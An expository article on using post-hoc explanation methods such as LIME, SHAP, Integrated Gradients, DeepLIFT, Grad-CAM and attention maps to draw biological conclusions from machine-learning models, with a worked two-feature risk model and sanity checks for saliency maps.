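# Post-hoc explanation of machine-learning models as a source of scientific knowledge in biomedicine

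## From a prediction to a claim about biology: the steps involved

Post-hoc explanation is the practice of taking a finished machine-learning model and describing, without changing it, what its predictions depend on. Software developers use it to find faults. Biologists and clinicians instead train a model to predict a disease, a drug response or the activity of a gene, work out which parts of the input drive the predictions, and treat the result as a clue about the biology. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, count neuroscience, biochemistry and medicine among the fields where this is now routine. The prediction may have little practical use, as with diabetes, which a clinic can diagnose with a blood test. The researchers want a lead on what the disease does to the body or what causes it.

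For example, in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) took tissue from 100 living donors who underwent pancreatic surgery, 35 of whom had type 2 diabetes. The team stained thin sections to make particular cell types stand out, scanned them under the microscope, and labelled each scan with the donor's diabetes status. They then trained neural networks on the scans of 75 donors and kept the other 25 for a final check. In this kind of training, called supervised learning, an algorithm compares the network's output for each image with the known answer and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the error. The trained network can then produce a diabetes score for a new image. No one specified what diabetic tissue looks like. Pathologists could not have done so with confidence, because no single known trait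 of the tissue reliably separates the two groups.

### Why the weights are not biological quantities

The researchers could have interpreted the model directly if it had been a simple regression. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with school grades in Portugal, which run from 0 to 20. Their fitted line predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 + 0.77*x*, where *x* is the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average Portuguese grade. The 0.77 describes the pupils as well as the equation. Pupils one point apart in Portuguese are, on average, about three quarters of a point apart in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91.

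Biomedical regressions work the same way. Klein and colleagues later fitted a logistic regression to quantities measured on their slides. The coefficient for the distance between islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas) and the nearest fat cell was −0.633 per standard deviation. In a logistic model, a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so a donor whose islets lie one standard deviation farther from fat has about 0.53 times the odds of diabetes, other variables in the model being equal. The coefficient can be interpreted in this way, but the interpretation depends on the model's assumptions, and the number can change when the analyst adds or drops a variable.

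A neural network has no counterpart to the 0.77, because its individual weights don't measure anything on their own. For example, a hidden unit, which is an intermediate step in the network's calculation, might multiply an input *x* by an incoming weight of 3, replace any negative result with zero (a rule called ReLU), and multiply the result by an outgoing weight of 2. If the incoming weight were ten times larger and the outgoing weight ten times smaller (30 and 0.2), the unit would still contribute 6*x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise.

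Swapping units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves every output unchanged. For a layer of *d* hidden units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* gives *d*! equivalent orderings and, with ReLU, one free scaling factor per unit.

Ten units allow 3,628,800 orderings by the formula in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave the output of other kinds of network the same. If tanh replaces ReLU, rescaling no longer works, but reversing the signs of both a unit's incoming and outgoing weights does, so even the sign of a weight carries no information by itself. In the attention layers of transformers, the kind of network that encoded the pancreas images, one can multiply one block of weights by any invertible matrix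 and undo the effect in another block.

An analyst could remove the symmetry by fixing a convention for order and scale, but each weight's effect would still depend on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues note that in a network for the school grades, a high value of a single first-layer weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged. Single units do not correspond neatly to things in the world either. For example, one unit in a well-studied image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Each part of a regression stands for something, a property that Freiesleben and colleagues call elementwise representationality, whereas on their account a network represents the phenomenon only as a whole. All the reordered and rescaled versions of a network return the same score for the same slide, and most explanation methods are designed to describe this shared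 behaviour.

### Three objects and two gaps

Oh and Jin describe the situation with three objects. The phenomenon, *f*, is the biological process under study, treated as a function from an input (a tissue section) to an outcome (diabetes or not). The trained model, *h*, is the function that training selected from all those the network's design can express. The explanation, *g*, is whatever an explanation method returns for *h*: a heat map over an image, a ranking of genes, a simple formula. If *E* stands for the explanation function, the procedure that turns a model into an explanation, then *g* = *E*(*h*). The whole chain is

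*f* ← *h* ← *g*

where each arrow means "approximates". The explanation is a model of the model, one remove further from the tissue.

Treating a disease as a function is a simplification. A tissue section does not fully determine whether its donor has diabetes, so even the best possible *h* would make some errors. A function also leaves out much of what a biologist wants to know, because it only pairs inputs with outcomes, and many different mechanisms could produce the same pairs. Oh and Jin use "the structure of the phenomenon" to mean its causal or mechanistic organisation, beyond the regularities that allow prediction.

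A mismatch can occur at each arrow. The model may differ from the phenomenon, giving healthy donors high scores or diabetic donors low ones. Reliability is the degree to which the model's predictions match actual outcomes. Researchers check it on cases not used in training, such as the 25 reserved donors or patients from other hospitals. The explanation may also differ from the model. For example, a heat map may highlight fat cells even though the score would stay the same without them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the trained model computes. One way to check it is to alter the highlighted part of the input and see whether the prediction changes.

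Predictive accuracy and the faithfulness of an explanation are separate checks. A model that predicts very well can come with a misleading heat map. An explanation can also be faithful to a model that predicts no better than chance, because it only has to describe correctly what the model computes.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

People want explanations of models for two different reasons, and Freiesleben and colleagues attribute much of the dispute over explanation methods to confusing the two. Someone auditing a model wants to find out whether it is sound. The auditor is sceptical and already knows, at least roughly, what a proper basis for the prediction would be. The two hospitals that supplied the pancreas tissue differed in their share of diabetic donors, so a network might have gained accuracy by recognising the hospital, perhaps from a slight difference in stain colour.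 An auditor would search the heat maps for signs of this.

In scientific inference, by contrast, the scientist provisionally trusts the model and hopes to learn something from it about the disease that she does not yet know. Klein and colleagues state this as their purpose. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly distinguishes understanding a model from understanding a phenomenon.

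The purpose affects which explanations are useful. An auditor may well care how a model responds to a combination of features that no patient has, because a robust program should not fail on odd inputs, but for a scientist this behaviour is a distraction. Similarly, an audit succeeds if a heat map reveals that the model relies on stain colour, but a scientist learns nothing about diabetes from that result. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend auditing first, and drawing conclusions about the world from the model only after several rounds of checking and improvement.

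### How strong a claim?

Suppose the heat maps repeatedly highlight fat cells. The most modest claim is that the model's output depends on these cells. This is a claim about software, and experiments on the software can settle it.

The claim that fat cells are associated with diabetes is about people. It means that some measurable feature of the fat differs between donors with and without the disease, which can be tested by measuring the fat and comparing the groups, without using the model. The claim that fat cells help cause diabetes goes further, since it implies that altering the fat would change who falls ill, or how badly. An association doesn't establish this, because fat might harm the islets, diabetes might change the fat, or a third factor such as age might affect both. Supervised models capture associations in the data they received, as Freiesleben and colleagues stress, and a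 causal conclusion needs either data from interventions or strong assumptions from elsewhere. The conference abstract *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models* makes the same distinction in terms of two kinds of cause, the features that a model uses to make its predictions and whatever in the world allows those features to predict.

The three claims do not form a hierarchy in which each one guarantees the one below it. A model may use a feature that has no association with the disease, for instance to cancel out noise in another feature. It may also ignore a genuine cause because another feature carries the same information, so a heat map can be perfectly faithful to the model and still omit a cause. In practice, papers tend to blur the claims together. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that researchers generally know their explanations describe the model, but often imply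 that the finding also holds for the world.

Causal accounts also differ in how much they claim. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does. For example, "Fat cells close to the islets could release substances that impair insulin secretion" is a how-possibly explanation of one part of diabetes. Replacing "could" with "do" makes it a how-actually explanation, which requires evidence that the release happens in patients and impairs their insulin secretion.

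William Dray introduced the notion of a how-possibly explanation in 1957, and philosophers still dispute its exact boundary. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, asks what distinguishes the two kinds of explanation when they come from a highly idealised model. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) divides how-possibly explanations by function. Some demonstrate a possible process, as the sentence about fat cells tries to, and others show where the thing to be explained fits within a constrained space of possibilities. Emily Sullivan applied the distinction to machine learning. She holds that a machine-learning model provides how-possibly explanations until researchers reduce "link uncertainty", which is uncertainty about how the model connects to its target (summarised in Jensen 2025, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*).

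### Models that need no separate explanation

Researchers can avoid the second gap by restricting *h* from the start to forms that a person can follow, such as a short regression or a small decision tree. Oh contrasts these intrinsically interpretable models with post-hoc explanation, which allows *h* to be of any complexity and adds *g* afterwards. An interpretable model needs no *g*, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent *h*. However, *h* may still differ from *f*, and the associations it contains may still not be causal.

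A readable model can be less accurate than a more complex one. In the school example, replacing the one-variable line with a neural network cut the mean squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. However, the network also received all the other recorded facts about each pupil, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its more flexible form. For images, a regression with one coefficient per pixel would be transparent, but its coefficients would have no biological meaning because the same pixel position shows an islet in one donor and fat in another. A readable model of tissue needs inputs that already have biological names, and post-hoc explanation can suggest candidates for these inputs.

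That route has five steps:

1. Train. Researchers collect inputs with known outcomes, fit *h*, and check its reliability on cases they held back.
2. Explain. They apply *E* to *h* and obtain *g*, for the pancreas a set of heat maps.
3. Name a hypothesis. Someone has to put into words what the highlighted regions have in common. Heat maps show where the important regions are, as Klein and colleagues point out, and leave open why they matter. A bright patch with an islet beside some fat cells fits "there is more fat", "the fat forms larger clusters" and "the fat lies closer to the islets" equally well, and choosing among these takes knowledge of the organ.
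4. Measure. The researchers turn the named feature into a quantity, such as the distance from each islet to the nearest fat cell, and compute it from the tissue without using the model's diabetes score.
5. Test. They examine whether the quantity goes with the disease once they allow for age, body weight and the like, preferably in new patients. For a causal claim they alter the feature itself, in cells, animals or people, and observe what happens to the outcome.

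Oh draws the sequence as a cycle because test results, together with what biologists already know, guide which explanation method researchers choose and which model behaviour they examine next.

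## How explanation functions are computed

After training and checking a model, researchers apply an explanation function to it. Most explanation functions used in biomedicine return attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature (such as a gene, a DNA letter or a pixel) contributed to a prediction. "Contributed" can mean several things, even in a model with only two features.

Suppose a trained model *h* scores a patient's risk of some disease from a gene variant, *A*, and smoking, *B*. Each feature equals 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the model computes

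*h* = 2*A* + *B* + 3*AB*

A patient with neither feature scores 0. The variant alone gives a score of 2, smoking alone gives 1, and the two together give 6. The interaction term 3*AB* adds 3 points only when both features are present.

Each feature's contribution for the patient who scores 6 can be measured by removing that feature and recording how far the score drops. Removing the variant lowers the score to 1, a drop of 5, and removing smoking lowers it to 2, a drop of 4. The drops sum to 9, more than the patient's 6 points, because removing either feature also removes the interaction, so its 3 points are counted twice.

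A researcher can explain this model by reading its formula, but has to pick an explanation method for a network that takes 20,000 genes as input. Each method depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, and most also depend on a choice about how to divide an effect that features produce jointly.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest approach is to change part of the input and record how the prediction changes. When the input is a DNA sequence, researchers call this in-silico (computer-simulated) mutagenesis. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje credit Zhou and Troyanskaya (2015) with this use of virtual mutations.

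The program takes a DNA sequence and a model that predicts something about it, such as whether a certain protein binds there. It records the prediction for the original sequence, then replaces the first letter with each of the three alternatives in turn, notes how the prediction changes each time, restores the letter and moves to the next position. A sequence of 1,000 letters requires 3,000 altered copies. The output is a table of changes in the prediction by position and substituted letter, usually displayed as a heat map. A short run of positions where almost any substitution lowers the prediction suggests that the model responds to a binding site there.

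For images, the equivalent is to cover one patch at a time. For tables of clinical or molecular measurements, a common variant is permutation importance, in which the analyst shuffles one column among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This gives one score per feature for the whole dataset instead of one per patient. Hasnain, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for multi-omics in precision medicine*, list the comparison of whole omics layers among its uses. (Omics data are large-scale molecular measurements, such as the activity of every gene or the amounts of many proteins.)

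The researcher chooses the replacement. For DNA the options are obvious, since a letter can only be replaced with one of three others. A patch of an X-ray could be replaced with black, grey or a blur of its surroundings, and the model's output may differ for each.

The results of single changes are easy to interpret because they resemble a laboratory experiment, but they can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both receive a score of zero even though the output depends entirely on them. A DNA sequence with two copies of a binding site could behave the same way if one copy is enough. Single changes can also give features too much weight when they interact, as in the risk model.

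Changing features in pairs would reveal both problems. In the risk model, taking the score with both features, subtracting the two scores with one feature, and adding the score with neither gives 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3, which is the interaction. However, a sequence of 1,000 letters has 499,500 pairs of positions and nine ways to change each pair, so a full scan would require about 4.5 million predictions.

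### Local surrogate models

Instead of changing one feature at a time, a program can change many at random and summarise the results with a simple model. This is the idea behind LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's predictions and no access to its internals. It works as follows:

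1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a clinical note or the "superpixels" of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with a random selection of parts switched off, for instance by greying out superpixels.
3. Run the trained model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
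5. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, with a limit on how many parts it may use.

The linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. The researcher has to choose how to divide the input, what counts as "off", how many copies to make, how wide the kernel is and how many parts to keep. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a general benchmark of explanation methods, used 5,000 copies and reported the top 10 features.

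The kernel width affects the coefficients even in the risk model, where only four copies are possible. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting line has coefficients of 3.5 for *A* and 2.5 for *B*. If *D*² is the number of features switched off and σ = 1, the coefficients rise to about 4.19 and 3.19. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 5 and 4, the values obtained by removing each feature alone. A wide kernel averages the effect of smoking over people with and without the variant, while a narrow one describes only cases close to this patient.

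The narrow surrogate is −3 + 5*A* + 4*B*. It exactly reproduces the patient's score of 6 and the scores after removing either feature alone, but it gives −3 for a person with neither feature, whose real score is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues note that analysts can measure how well a surrogate fits the model on the perturbed copies, and they suggest presenting this measure with the explanation. They also acknowledge that a given set of parts cannot explain some behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so switching superpixels on and off cannot explain the label.

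LIME is popular for medical images and electronic health records, according to Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*. They caution that LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations on different runs. Genomics researchers also fit surrogates to a model's predictions for mutated copies of a DNA sequence.

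### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the members and the prediction is the proceeds. The features enter one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the prediction when it enters. Because a feature's credit depends on the order of entry, the rule averages the credit over all possible orders.

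The two features in the risk model can enter in either order. If the variant enters first, it raises the score from 0 to 2 and smoking then raises it from 2 to 6, so the variant gets a credit of 2 and smoking gets 4. If smoking enters first, it gets 1 and the variant gets 5. The average credits are 3.5 for the variant and 2.5 for smoking. They sum to 6 and split the interaction evenly between the two features.

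For *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those features are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it equals 1/2 for each *S*.

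Several groups had already applied this rule to models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They considered explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The numbers, plus a base value, add up to the prediction.
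- Features that are missing from the input receive zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

The proof assumes that *v*(*S*) is already defined, but most models cannot run with missing inputs. SHAP defines *v*(*S*) as the average prediction given the known features. Software usually fills in the missing features with values from a background sample of other patients. Analysts disagree on whether the filled-in values should preserve the correlations between features (conditional Shapley values) or ignore them (marginal Shapley values).

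Shapley values depend on the background sample. Suppose half of all patients carry the variant and half smoke, independently. The average score is then 2.25 instead of 0, and the same patient's Shapley values are 2.125 for the variant and 1.625 for smoking. They sum to 3.75, the difference between this patient's score and the average. A patient with neither feature, who received zeros against the earlier baseline, now receives −1.375 for lacking the variant and −0.875 for not smoking. Both sets of values are correct, but the first is relative to someone with neither risk factor and the second is relative to the population average.

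The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because *M* features form 2^*M* subsets, which is more than a million for twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the values by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with weights that they derived from the Shapley conditions. These weights make the surrogate match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. In the risk model, the two coefficients must therefore sum to 6, and the closest fit to the remaining two cases is again 3.5 and 2.5.

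SHAP values can be computed faster for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the regression on Portuguese school grades, a grade in Portuguese two points above average would have a SHAP value of 0.77 × 2 = 1.54 points. For decision trees, a program called TreeExplainer uses the structure of the trees to speed up the calculation. The benchmark in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used TreeExplainer where possible and Kernel SHAP with 100 background samples otherwise.

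SHAP is commonly used on tables of named features. Eshkiki and colleagues found it in searches for molecular markers of Alzheimer's disease and colorectal cancer, and in models that predict stroke from health records. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data* (Toussaint, Leiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a network by Tang and Gottlieb that uses the activity of a patient's genes to predict how sensitive their cancer is to a drug. SHAP then scores the genes for each patient, and averaging the absolute values of these scores over many patients ranks the genes for the whole group.

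One number per gene cannot show whether genes act together. The model 3.5*A* + 2.5*B* has no interaction, but it gives the patient with both features the same prediction and, from the zero baseline, the same Shapley values as the risk model. If the variant were absent, the score would fall by 3.5 in the model without an interaction and by 5 in the risk model. This matters for cancer drugs, where a combination of genes may determine the response. *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (2026) notes that most drug-response studies still use one-gene-at-a-time methods such as SHAP.

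### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

If the model is a neural network and the researcher can see inside it, a faster option is to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when each feature changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network, also used in training, gives these rates for every pixel or DNA letter at once. The rates can be displayed as an image, called a saliency map.

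Calculating the slope of the risk model requires treating *A* and *B* as continuous variables. The slope for *A* is 2 + 3*B*, and the slope for *B* is 1 + 3*A*. For the patient with both features, these are 5 and 4. They equal the effects of removing each feature alone, but only because the model is linear in each feature separately.

In a real network, the slope at one point can differ greatly from the effect of removing the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input's gradient-based attribution is also zero, even though the output depends only on that input.

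Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, requires a baseline, a neutral input for comparison. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*h*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

The variable α is the fraction of the path covered so far. For the risk model with a baseline of zero, both features equal α along the path. The slope for *A* is therefore 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5 over the path, and the slope for *B* is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. For the network with the flat stretch, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The input's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the entire output.

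Computers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The attributions should add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so the analyst can check whether there were enough steps.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the risk model, but they measure different things. If the interaction were 3*A*²*B* instead of 3*AB*, every possible patient would have the same score, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The Shapley values from a zero baseline would still be 3.5 and 2.5, but Integrated Gradients would now give 4 and 2. Integrated Gradients depends on what the model computes at points along the path, such as a patient who has half a gene variant, and the two formulas differ at those points. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, a model that returns the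 smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, while the Shapley rule divides it equally. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

They nevertheless used a list of desirable properties to argue that the straight path was the natural choice. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of conditions that do single out the straight path. Such theorems can justify the path, but the researcher still has to choose where it starts.

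DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on both and records how much every internal unit differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference in each unit's output among that unit's inputs, until it reaches the original features. For a unit with a single input, the basic rule uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the network with the flat stretch, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the ratio is 1/2 and the input receives 2 × 1/2 = 1. DeepLIFT gets this answer in one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens.

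But this faster calculation can give answers that depend on how the network is wired. The smaller of *A* and *B* equals *A* − ReLU(*A* − *B*), and it also equals *B* − ReLU(*B* − *A*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network could compute the interaction in the risk model as three times the smaller feature, using either expression, without changing any patient's score. With a zero reference, however, DeepLIFT's basic rule would return 5 and 1 for the first wiring and 2 and 4 for the second (if the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as is usual). Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because two networks that compute the same function ought to have the same explanation. RevealCancel, a refined rule in the DeepLIFT paper, treats positive and negative influences separately and returns 3.5 and 2.5 for both wirings.

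In biology there is often no obvious neutral input to use as a baseline. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results with an artificial input that had the average frequency of each letter at every position. They also obtained sensible results by averaging the scores over shuffled versions of the sequence. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, but in a chest X-ray black also means air. Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero no matter how much the model depends on it being black. For gene activity, a baseline of zero describes a cell with every gene switched off, which is not a living cell. Two extensions, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, average over many baselines to avoid depending on one, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, but the researcher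 must still choose the sample of baselines.

Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, also relies on gradients but needs no baseline. The network's last convolutional layer contains coarse maps, each of which shows where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each map affects the score for a diagnosis, weights the maps accordingly, adds them up, and lays the result over the scan as a heat map. The heat map is only as detailed as that layer, which may divide the whole image into a 7 × 7 grid, so it can point to a region of a lung but not trace the edge of a small nodule. The researcher chooses which layer to use and which diagnosis to explain.

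### Attention scores

Transformers divide their input into pieces, such as short stretches of DNA or patches of a tissue slide, and repeatedly mix information between them. For each piece, the network computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one piece with the keys of all the others to get match scores, and a function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the values using these weights and passes the result on.

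An attention map displays the weights a model assigns to parts of its input. The model computes these weights as part of its prediction, so the map requires no perturbation, surrogate or baseline. In cancer pathology, a slide is often too large for a network to process at once. The software cuts it into patches and predicts from their weighted average, and researchers can overlay the weights on the slide as a heat map. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer* describes this for models that predict how long patients will survive. *Regulating genome language models* covers similar displays for DNABERT and other transformers trained on DNA. If such a model predicts that a stretch of DNA is a promoter, where the reading of a gene begins, its attention might concentrate on a known promoter element such as the TATA box.

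Attention weights have no plus or minus sign, so a heavily weighted patch may raise or lower the predicted risk. They also leave out the values they multiply. If two patches both have a value of 6, the average is 6 however the network divides its attention. Similarly, transformers with different weights could compute the risk model's formula equally well, so the formula does not determine attention scores for *A* and *B*. A large model also produces many attention maps for a single input (144 if it has twelve layers with twelve parallel "heads" each), and the researcher decides which to show or how to combine them. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, instead search the activity of a network's units for recognisable features.

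### Counterfactual images

Another family of methods returns a new image that shows how the scan would have to differ for the model to change its prediction. This image can suggest what the model responds to, as well as where it is in the scan. These methods require a second network, a generative model trained to produce realistic images of the same kind. One common design compresses an image into a short list of numbers, *z*, and can produce an image *G*(*z*) from any such list.

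The program compresses the patient's scan into *z* and then looks for a nearby list *z*′ that minimises

loss(*h*(*G*(*z*′)), target) + λ × distance(*z*′, *z*)

The first term is small when the trained model gives the new image the desired score, such as the score of a healthy person. The second keeps the new image close to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A researcher compares the two images and may notice that the tissue has become denser or that a border has moved.

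In the risk model, the counterpart is the smallest change that takes a patient below some threshold. If scores of 1.5 and above count as high risk, removing the variant is enough because it lowers the score to 1, but removing smoking only lowers it to 2. If the threshold is 3, either change works. The answer therefore depends on the threshold, and none of the attribution methods used one.

The generative model also affects the result. If two features nearly always occur together in the images it learned from, it may remove both even though the trained model responds to only one. But a generator that has learned anatomy avoids the greyed-out patches and other unnatural inputs that simpler methods produce. Eshkiki and colleagues describe MiMICRI, a tool for heart images that makes anatomically plausible changes, such as a thicker ventricle wall. They expect such methods to be slow for detailed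 three-dimensional scans.

The methods give these results for the patient who has both risk factors:

| Method and settings | What the numbers measure | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Fall in the score without the feature | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient | Slope at this patient | 5 | 4 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | Slope of a line fitted mainly to similar cases | 4.19 | 3.19 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | Average gain over all orders of entry | 3.5 | 2.5 |
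| Shapley values, population background | The same, relative to the average patient | 2.125 | 1.625 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Average slope on the way from zero | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual, threshold 1.5 | Smallest change that ends the high-risk label | remove | keep |

### How often researchers use each family

Toussaint and colleagues reviewed 405 papers that applied explainable machine learning to omics data between 2010 and May 2023. The most common approach, used in 166 papers (41%), was feature relevance, which includes SHAP and DeepLIFT. Another 52 papers relied mainly on visual explanations, 16 on local explanations such as LIME, and 14 on simplified versions of the model. Most of the rest used models that were readable from the start or had a specially modified design. A 2025 review of a narrower field, *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood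 Cancers*, also found feature-importance rankings in 45 studies, about half of those it covered, but it defined this category loosely and included several older ways of ranking features.

Heat maps are the most common form of explanation in imaging. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, examined 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, of which 305 explained their models only after training. Of these, 163 (53%) used visualisation, 111 (36%) used feature relevance and 5 used surrogate models. The first two categories overlap, because a heat map of pixel scores fits both definitions.

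*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, an October 2026 review, found Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of 32 studies and SHAP in only 2. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, including 36 of Grad-CAM, 9 of attention maps and 6 of SHAP.

SHAP is the most common explanation method for tabular data. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinical tools mostly use SHAP or LIME for tabular data, Grad-CAM for images, and attention for text and DNA sequences. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found that, across the sciences, 39 of 56 papers that used explanation methods for discovery used SHAP. That share is probably too high, because "SHAP" was the only method name among the literature search's keywords.

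A method's popularity is a poor guide to whether it suits a given question, and the choice of method can change which genes a laboratory follows up. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* applied several methods to models that predict survival from gene activity in 15 types of cancer, and took the 100 highest-ranked genes from each method. With DeepSHAP, a median of 37.5 of the 100 genes were associated with survival when tested individually. The median was 24% lower with permutation importance and 32% lower with layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT. This comparison favours DeepSHAP for choosing candidate genes, but it does not show that DeepSHAP describes the models more faithfully, because the models may also rely on genes that are not individually associated with survival.

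## When the explanation misdescribes the model

A heat map or gene ranking can look convincing even when it describes the trained model badly. Researchers can check a model's predictions against patients' outcomes, but they usually have no readable description of what the model computes to check an explanation against. If they had one, they would not need the explanation. They therefore check for properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, it should change when the model changes, and altering the features it ranks highest should alter the prediction.

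### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. They recomputed the saliency maps after each step. Once all the weights were random, the network's output had nothing to do with the object, so a map of what the network had learned should have changed completely.

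Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps differed between the trained network and the random one. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the backward pass, stayed almost the same, as did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Someone who saw only the guided maps could not have told which network produced them.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. After they randomized the weights in several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the sizes of the pixel scores still correlated with the original ones. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation fell to about zero when signs were included. The outline remains visible because, with a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large scores and black pixels get zero, even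 if the gradients are random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small greyscale images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

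They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. An edge detector would also outline a tumour in a medical scan, and a radiologist could mistake that outline for evidence that the network had found the tumour.

A later replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produces different maps when the model's weights are randomized. The worst failures are therefore limited to particular methods. However, this test is minimal, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong things.

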